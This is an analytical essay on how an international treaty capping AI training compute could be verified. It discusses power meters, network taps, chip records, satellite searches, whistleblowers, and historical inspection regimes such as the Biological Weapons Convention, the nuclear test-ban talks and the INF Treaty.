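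Measuring the amount of hidden computing is harder than recognising training. Suppose the declared work could use anywhere from 100 to 130 megawatt-hours. The company could do it with 100 and use the other 30 for secret work, and the meter reading of 130 would still be plausible. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured Nvidia's older A100 chips for *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) and found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's capacity. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% in the best case.

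If those shares also held for H100s and inspectors measured only power, the company could hide about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its 2,000 chips in 30 days, twice the forbidden amount. Under the strictest conditions, it could still hide about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban but far above the 10²² at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Inspectors therefore need other methods to enforce a low threshold.

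### Network taps

A secretly trained model is of little use to the company until its weights or answers leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The company stores the data, and inspectors receive only the hashes. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the company has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

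The company might try to hide messages in the timing of its traffic or in spare fields of the data packets, so the device would change the timing and overwrite those fields with random numbers that both sides helped to generate. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not stop secret training inside the site, so guards would still have to prevent anyone from carrying the results out.

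Restricting the network is a simpler alternative. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers, but not enough data for the groups to train together efficiently. The company's 1,000 inference chips would form eight groups of 125. One group alone would need nearly eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the restriction would give inspectors time but would not make a violation impossible.

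### Signed records from the chips

Chips could keep their own log of which software they ran and sign it with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart point to Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a security feature that can keep data private and ensure that a chip runs only approved code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that security features in chips could eventually leave inspectors with less uncertainty than any other method. For the example run, the logs would show which training code each of the 1,000 chips ran and when.

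*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to connect such records. Each record contains hashes of the weights before and after an update, and the second hash in one record has to match the first hash in the next, so the company could not insert weights from another run unnoticed.

But a chip's owner can spend as long as it likes attacking the chip in private. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes another way to audit training, calls hardware security "an important but incomplete trust boundary" because researchers keep finding weaknesses. A state might also corrupt the chip during manufacture. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test a separate guard processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The guard could sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that somebody still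 had to design and manufacture tamper-proof enclosures.

### Re-running samples

Inspectors can also repeat parts of the training and see whether they get the same result. In the method of *SciCheck* (2026), the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and hands over hashes of them before learning which parts the inspectors will choose. The inspectors then start from one set of saved weights, use the declared data and calculate:

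error = distance between the repeated and claimed final weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the repeated part

When inspectors repeat part of a run, small differences from the developer's results are normal because chips may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Inspectors set a tolerance by first repeating parts of a run they know to be honest and measuring the differences. They reject the developer's run if any sample differs by more than this tolerance.

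A fairly small sample can be enough to detect false records. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose the example run has 10,000 parts and the company has falsified 1% of them. Repeating 300 parts chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. This would take 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or more than three days on 128 H100s, and the work would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart call such infrastructure "a tall order".

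People who work on these methods disagree about how practical exact repetition is. A commenter on Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026) objected that a single unpredictable component in the software would prevent it, and that developers would have to freeze or constantly recheck everything they used. Cankaya replied that inference is usually repeatable under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this but maintained that training is harder. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. A training cap needs the checks on training first, because it is meant to prevent dangerous models from being created.

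Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the repetition. A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector confirm that a statement is true without seeing the data behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the technique could work for the largest models. For now, enforcing rules based on training compute depends on developers' own reports.

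Even a perfect proof of the declared run would not rule out a second run at the same site. Inspectors would therefore add up the time all the chips were in use. In 30 days, the 2,000 chips provide 1.44 million chip-hours, of which the declared run takes about 347,000. If inspectors confirm that inference used another million, the remaining 93,000 are enough for about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little for a forbidden run but 13 times the monitoring threshold. The company could also understate its efficiency. If it claimed to use 40% of the chips' peak speed but reached 50%, it would finish the declared run early and gain another 69,000 chip-hours.

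### Six layers and five years

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-running. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, should be able to reveal a violation by itself. If the company in the example sabotaged the power monitor, its network traffic might still fail to match its declaration, or an engineer might report the sabotage.

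The benefit depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If three layers each miss a violation half the time and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in eight. But the network and sensor layers may both need a trusted cluster to analyse confidential data, so an attack on that cluster could disable both. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of advanced chips for months. Their plan would be less useful for a treaty that had to cover clusters of a few dozen chips.

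They expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start much sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain because a government may be able to keep a small, loyal group quiet.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think states could already use existing hardware to verify agreements to pool resources and, within political limits, agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks. They think states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, including building special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked. Their estimate is fairly cautious because they assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss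 and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

Trump's adviser David Sacks has used the lack of verification as an argument against any deal. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is largely right that a cap on training can't be verified today, but inspectors could use existing equipment to verify how many chips are at declared sites and whether they have been switched off. If Harack and colleagues are right in their five-year estimate, governments could also make a training cap verifiable by paying for the research.

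Some American and Chinese researchers are already working on this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) distinguishes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Resident inspectors presumably belong to the first, re-running and mathematical proofs to the second, and monitoring equipment in chips or data centres to the third. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, and calls for more testing with the authorities and companies concerned.

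### Tests in 2026

The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers in a research cluster with verification equipment. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures, so the evidence should be more convincing than a company's test of its own product.

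The experimental evidence is still limited. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson all took their measurements on a single H200 chip that Amodo hosts, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Nobody has shown that the methods work together on thousands of chips against a government that is trying to cheat.

The American think-tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. A joint test on a small cluster would be a modest start that wouldn't require either side to accept a limit first.

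### Powers that governments already have

China has more legal authority to inspect AI training than the United States does. Its binding rules on generative AI services let regulators examine training data and algorithms, as Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. The rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. They might therefore not cover a laboratory that trained a model only for its own research or for the army, which is the kind of project a treaty would most need to cover.

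Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of oversight in an essay on 12 September (the date given in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Independent evaluators would work inside each laboratory with the same access as employees. They would follow training as it happened, with extra checks if a model showed certain dangerous abilities. They would be well placed to notice if a training run differed from its declaration. But no American law requires companies to admit them, and no Chinese rule gives outside evaluators a continuing role during training.

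Both countries also lack a strong national inspectorate. The main US agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same column, says that many of the best experts in China work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to companies' models or internal logs. Each government could build a strong inspectorate before any treaty, and its inspectors could later accompany foreign ones, as China's nuclear authorities do with the IAEA.

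Some Chinese scholars would probably welcome technical checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong wants someone other than the developer to keep records of AI activity, in a form that nobody can secretly alter. Dong also points out that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The article is about AI safety in general, so it is not an endorsement of foreign inspections.

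### Whose equipment would they trust?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a monitoring system that the other built alone. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. A treaty might use such tracking to confirm that chips were at their declared sites, but Beijing would probably not accept it if only Washington controlled it.

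The distrust extends to software. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged flaws that allowed American surveillance. The Pentagon and other US agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems. These disputes make it hard to imagine Chinese inspectors relying on Nvidia's signed records, or American inspectors relying on a Chinese chip's, even though the disputes don't prove that either side has planted a backdoor.

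Examining the chips would not fully solve the problem. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique can reliably rule out sabotage by a highly capable state during design or manufacture. Some changes are too small to find easily, and nobody can repair them once the chip is in use.

One proposed network device uses simple optical splitters to send the same signal to each side's own equipment, so the two sides do not need a processor they both trust. The company can check that the inspectors receive only the correct hashes, and the inspectors can check the hashes without relying on the company's computers. Power measurements could work similarly, with an American and a Chinese meter on the same cable. The host would still have to check that the foreign meter contained no other equipment.

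## Finding undeclared data centres

Even thorough monitoring of declared sites would not reveal a covert project elsewhere. A government would look for one using records of chip sales and electricity use, satellite images and human sources. Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten pointed out in July 2026 that the large sites it had located held only 15%. These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents.

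The 15% figure is out of date. It matches a count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites. By 3 December 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, located sites held about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI, a research group with no legal powers, had roughly tripled the share it could locate in about a year. Many sites were therefore probably missing from the first count only because nobody had looked for them yet.

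Most of these owners were not trying to hide their sites, though, and most of the sites are American. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of 86 sites are in China and attributes this to the limits of open sources. If the two governments had only open sources, China would know far more about American data centres than the United States would know about Chinese ones.

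### Following the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips rather than spotting secret data centres. They expected developers to spread training across smaller sites, but a missing chip leaves a gap in the records whatever the size of the site.

Sales records usually identify a chip's owner but not its location. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that chipmakers often record a sale when they deliver to a company that assembles servers, which can be months before the chips are in use. The eventual owner may install them abroad or rent them to someone else. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted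 for. That figure is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since a million H100-equivalents is more than the AI company xAI had at the end of 2025.

Smuggling cases show how much investigators can learn without the buyer's help. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, the researchers guessed that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China's grey market and sales per seller, gave a fairly similar total.

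Some of the evidence comes from mismatched records. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap does not prove that the other 50,000 went to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar mismatch in customs records: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Procurement contracts can reveal even small purchases. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) used Chinese contracts to identify at least 56 restricted American-designed chips that universities and research institutes had bought within about six months.

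The United States can estimate China's computing power without China's permission, but not precisely enough to enforce a treaty. ChinaTalk puts China's compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A hidden data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would be only 1/300 of the width of that range, too small for the estimate to reveal. To narrow the range, China would have to open its chip factories' production records, and the United States would have to give China similar access to its companies' sales.

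The count could be much better if both governments cooperated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They would find most of these in enormous data centres and trace the rest through customer records. Out of a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would still be about 300,000.

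A government might also start diverting chips before it signed an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimated that a Chinese effort begun a year in advance could obtain 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, as quoted in a reader's comment on the project's *Additional research for Plan A*. That share of the same stock is about 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

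### Looking for the building

Satellites can photograph a state without its cooperation. They are the most familiar of the national technical means, a state's own tools for checking a rival. Epoch AI's researchers search commercial satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which warehouses and factories seldom have together. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched the county for cleared land and found some large buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

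Analysts can also use the pictures to estimate roughly how much computing a site can support. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could provide 210 megawatts of cooling. This was almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document. The group thinks its estimates of the electrical power available to a site's computers are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Foreign analysts could therefore notice if a state declared a site but greatly understated its size.

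Construction gives outsiders some warning. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and free satellite images are frequent enough to show workers clearing the ground. Analysts can study Chinese sites this way too. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. A state could still avoid giving this warning by installing chips in an existing building.

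Infrared images can show whether a site is running. The satellite company SatVu offers thermal images by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, DataCentreNews UK reports. The images do not show what the machines are calculating, and cryptocurrency mines also run large numbers of chips around the clock. The United States alone has at least 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts.

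Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is deliberately hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. A 10-megawatt site needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel.

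The 10-megawatt figure is based on one open study of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four misses are weak evidence for a general limit. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and can combine images with other information, so they may well find smaller sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. But searching a whole country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI warns that its own search may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of compute.

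The uncertainty is much greater if a government hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Even the smallest of these sites could exceed the strictest proposed training limit within days. More efficient chips will make the problem worse, because a 10-megawatt building will hold more compute each year.

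Aircraft and drones could take closer pictures, but they need permission to enter the other country's airspace and would see only the outside of the building. Finding chips hidden inside a declared data centre requires a different check. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the data centre with its design documents, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. This could reveal rooms missing from the plans.

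### Electricity use

A data centre draws a lot of power at a nearly constant rate, while demand in most commercial buildings rises by day and falls at night. Utility companies can see the difference in their records. Foreign governments usually don't have access to those records, so this method depends on the other state handing over accurate ones.

Even with honest records, many other electricity customers would look like data centres, because smelters, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power day and night. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures to show that smaller data centres are less distinctive.

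| Size in H100-equivalents | Power needed | Cooling visible from outside | Known data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units, unusual for so small a building | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000–30,000 |

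These counts probably leave out many Chinese sites and data centres that companies run for themselves. They also leave out other heavy users of power, including millions of commercial customers in the United States with a steady demand of around 0.1 megawatts.

With so many candidates, false alarms become a serious problem. If analysts screened 20,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts and wrongly flagged only 1% of them, they would have to investigate 200 legitimate sites to find perhaps one that broke the agreement. They could shorten the list by checking which flagged sites also had unexplained chip purchases.

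Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic signals could help investigate a suspected site, particularly an underground one. Somebody has to place them nearby, so they cannot be used to search a whole country. Intercepted internet traffic is weak evidence, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

### People who know

A covert project needs engineers, builders and managers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues think whistleblowers would be most valuable to the international inspectors, who have few other ways to learn about hidden chip stockpiles. They expect people to come forward because states would sign such a strict agreement only when many people were already worried about AI. This is plausible for the United States and Britain, but in China or Russia, an engineer who shared those worries would risk prison for telling a foreign inspector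 about a state secret.

A government can recruit spies in another state without that state's consent, but it needs consent to interview staff openly or protect whistleblowers there. The agreement could require each party to allow confidential interviews and forbid reprisals, though these promises would be hardest to trust in the countries where staff needed them most.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also fill the world with disinformation, and may make electronic communications less secure. But security services could also use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, according to the article. Closed states with heavy surveillance would probably gain most from that, so AI could leave the United States with fewer human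 sources in China.

### Combining weak sources

No single source is enough to find undeclared data centres, but several weak ones can be enough together, like the layers of checks at declared sites. This table shows which sources a government could use on its own.

| Source | What it can reveal | Cooperation needed from the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Chips with no known owner or location | None for published records or allied companies; essential for its own factories |
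| Satellites | Large sites, construction and heat | None |
| Aircraft | Closer detail of the same sites | Permission to fly |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Honest records from its utilities |
| Spies and defectors | Purpose, staff and plans | None |
| Whistleblower schemes and interviews | The same, from more people | Legal protection and access to staff |

Suppose a covert project begins, and in any year chip records have a 30% chance of revealing it, satellites 20% and human sources 10%. These are illustrative numbers. If the sources work independently, the chance that all of them miss it in one year is:

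0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

The chance of detection is therefore about 50% in the first year, 75% over two years (1 − 0.504²) and 97% over five years. A government planning a long project would have good reason to expect discovery.

The calculation is too optimistic if the sources share a blind spot. Suppose that no source can detect 40% of possible covert projects. To keep each source's average the same, the yearly chances of detecting the remaining projects must be 50%, 33% and 17%. More of the sources' detections would then overlap, so together they would find about 72% of the detectable projects in a year, or 43% of all projects. The total would rise to only 55% after two years and could never pass 60%.

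Searches are likely to miss small data centres, which have less visible cooling, use less power and employ fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent methods. One can catch a large site that the other misses, but their figures show that both fail as sites get smaller. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work if a state split its project among fairly small clusters. A government with good satellites would therefore gain more from better chip records than from another way of looking at buildings.

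A closed military area could be another blind spot, since foreigners cannot visit and the staff are closely watched. A second year of searching may also add less than the formula implies, because a building that looked ordinary to satellites one year will probably look ordinary the next.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors and leaves detection entirely to outsiders. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

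The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme, and expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products while secretly working on weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people.

Western governments were suspicious early on. American satellites photographed possible weapons plants in the 1970s, but the pictures could not show what the plants made. In April 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. When the United States demanded an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some American scientists found this plausible for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate in the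 city, and reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

The decisive evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had believed. British and American officials confronted the Soviet government and visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied that the work was for weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States, where he described preparations to produce anthrax and smallpox weapons on an industrial scale.

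Alibek also said he had long believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. The United States had ended its offensive programme more than 20 years earlier, but without inspections it had no good way to convince a suspicious rival of this.

This history is a reason not to rely mainly on whistleblowers. The programme had a very large staff but produced only one decisive defector in about 14 and a half years, a rate of roughly 7% a year. A single case cannot establish a rate for AI, and an engineer today can copy documents and contact foreigners more easily than Pasechnik could. But a state with strong internal security can keep a large secret for a long time, and AI advances so fast that even a two-year delay in detection might be too long.

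A large AI project may be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme, which stayed secret for 14 years. A biological weapons programme can grow its material from a small sample, using equipment that also makes vaccines. A large AI project needs thousands of chips from a few factories and a steady supply of power. Small-scale AI research is closer to the Soviet case because it needs far fewer chips and much less power.

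Outsiders also had nothing to compare their evidence with under the convention. A suspicious Soviet plant was legal in itself, so Moscow only had to offer an innocent explanation for it. Under an AI agreement with a register of chips and sites, an undeclared cluster above the size limit would be a violation whatever it was used for. American analysts would only have to prove that a hidden Chinese data centre contained the chips, not that it was training a forbidden model, but they would probably need the right to go inside to prove even that.

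## Agreeing on inspection rights and protecting secrets

Before one government can inspect another's data centres, the two have to agree on how many visits are allowed each year, where, at what notice and by which inspectors. They also have to agree on whether the host can refuse a visit and what the inspectors may record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent nearly five years negotiating such terms when they tried to ban nuclear tests. Moscow twice accepted the principle of inspection and then withdrew its acceptance. The treaty they signed in 1963 has no inspectors and does not ban underground tests, which were the only kind that needed inspectors.

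### The test-ban talks, 1958–1963

Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the experts' report left unclear who would work at the posts and how the control organisation would decide that an event needed a visit. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began negotiations.

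The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over each inspection, but later gave this up. Meanwhile, the Americans became more demanding because new data wrongly suggested that underground tests were harder to identify than experts had thought. President Eisenhower also saw inspections as a way to open Soviet society to "qualified observers", so Moscow had some reason to think inspections were meant to do more than detect nuclear tests. In spring 1960, only two main issues remained, one of them the number of inspections, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

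The table gives the number of yearly inspections in the Soviet Union that each side proposed.

| Date | Soviet offer | American request |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| May 1961 | 3 | 12–20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12–20 |
| Late 1962 | 2–3 | 8–10 |
| April 1963 | 2–3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | Dropped in return for a partial ban |

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) explains that the number of inspections the United States sought in May 1961 depended on the number of seismic events. It would accept 12 inspections if instruments located no more than 60 sizeable events in a year, and wanted one more for every five events above that, up to 20. The Soviet figure followed no such formula. Khrushchev told Kennedy in June 1961 that more than three inspections would be espionage. His negotiators also wanted to replace the control system's single head with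 three administrators with equal rights, one from each main group of states. This could have brought back the Soviet veto in another form.

After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said the United States would accept two to four. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) insisted that the only figure he had offered was eight to ten, although his Soviet counterpart remembered him speaking earlier of a "small" number. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

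Dean thought that three inspections would amount to only one in practice. He expected that the United States would never want to have none left, and that after using the first it would face an argument about whether it could use the others. More inspections would also raise the chance of catching a cheat. If instruments recorded 60 unidentified events in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors visited events at random, three visits would have a 23% chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 47% and twenty visits 88%. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, which would improve these odds, but they might also visit a test site and find no proof.

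The United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on how inspections would work. If they could, Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, which would have narrowed the gap between the American demand for seven and the Soviet offer of three. An American paper from January 1963, attached to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, set out what the United States wanted. The inspecting side would choose among events that met agreed criteria, and the host could not object to a visit within the quota. Inspectors could fly low over 700–800 square kilometres, search the ground and drill. Half the team could come from countries allied with neither side. Observers from the host country would watch, and special arrangements would cover sensitive military areas.

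In the 1963 nuclear test ban talks, Moscow wanted to agree on the number of inspections first and the procedures later, and Washington wanted the reverse. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this an impasse in a joint letter to Khrushchev (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They raised the idea of a quota covering several years, which would have let each side save inspections for a suspicious period. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past) reported that the quota was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year.

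Kennedy also tried to calm the fear of spying. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), he offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors were travelling, provided they could confirm their location and search freely once they arrived. But on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would no longer accept even one inspection. He compared the American promise not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, and Khrushchev answered that it would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, as recorded in Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

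A government that is behind may fear inspectors as much as one with a valuable lead. Khrushchev had more to hide than nuclear tests. Llewellyn Thompson, the departing American ambassador, judged in July 1962 that the Soviet leader feared the Americans would locate his missiles, and that he probably cared even more about concealing his "relative weakness" (the State Department's *Editorial Note*). Khrushchev's memoirs confirm that he wanted to hide this weakness.

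The three countries agreed within ten days to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To win the support of American military leaders, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground testing (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). A comparable AI agreement might limit only the largest training runs, which outsiders can see, while governments put more money into small ones.

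### Why the superpowers let inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Their mobile launchers could move at night and evade satellites, so each side needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed almost unlimited access to any missile-related site, and the Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials then concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet visitors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA even recommended giving up inspections.

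From 1986 the Americans asked for much less. Each side would watch one former missile plant, and a sensor would show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could patrol the perimeter and watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years, but could not enter the plant. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

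Soviet leaders also changed their minds, deciding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. Both sides signed even though they knew that the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations. When the last of 654 SS-20 missiles was destroyed in May 1991, the American and Soviet team leaders signed the same inspection report (Harahan, 2019, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*).

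Later agreements used different combinations of numbers, notice and access.

| Agreement | Visits a year | Notice before inspectors arrive in the country | Where they may go | How the host protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Up to 20 for three years, then 15, then 10 | 16 hours | Listed sites, plus one plant gate in each country | Inspectors stay out of the monitored plant |
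| START, 1991 | About 28 | 16 hours | Listed sites, including some suspected of secret production | Containers too small for a missile stay closed |
| New START, 2010 | 18 | 32 hours | Listed bases and other missile and bomber sites | Host covers warheads while inspectors count them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections, 1997 | No fixed quota | 12 hours | Any site in any member state | Managed access |

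START's size rule would suit data centres well. If an agreement allowed unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, inspectors would have no reason to enter a room whose power supply could not run more than 16 chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the limit would be about 16 kilowatts.

### A right that nobody has used

All four governments formally agreed to challenge inspections when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of any suspected site in another member country, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

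The host can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see while they check the agreed question. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a random sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it keeps something closed, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, but they may watch the exits while they wait.

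Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting a data centre, and a delay of 108 hours would be far too long. A chemical plant is hard to remove in that time, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and delete the files soon afterwards.

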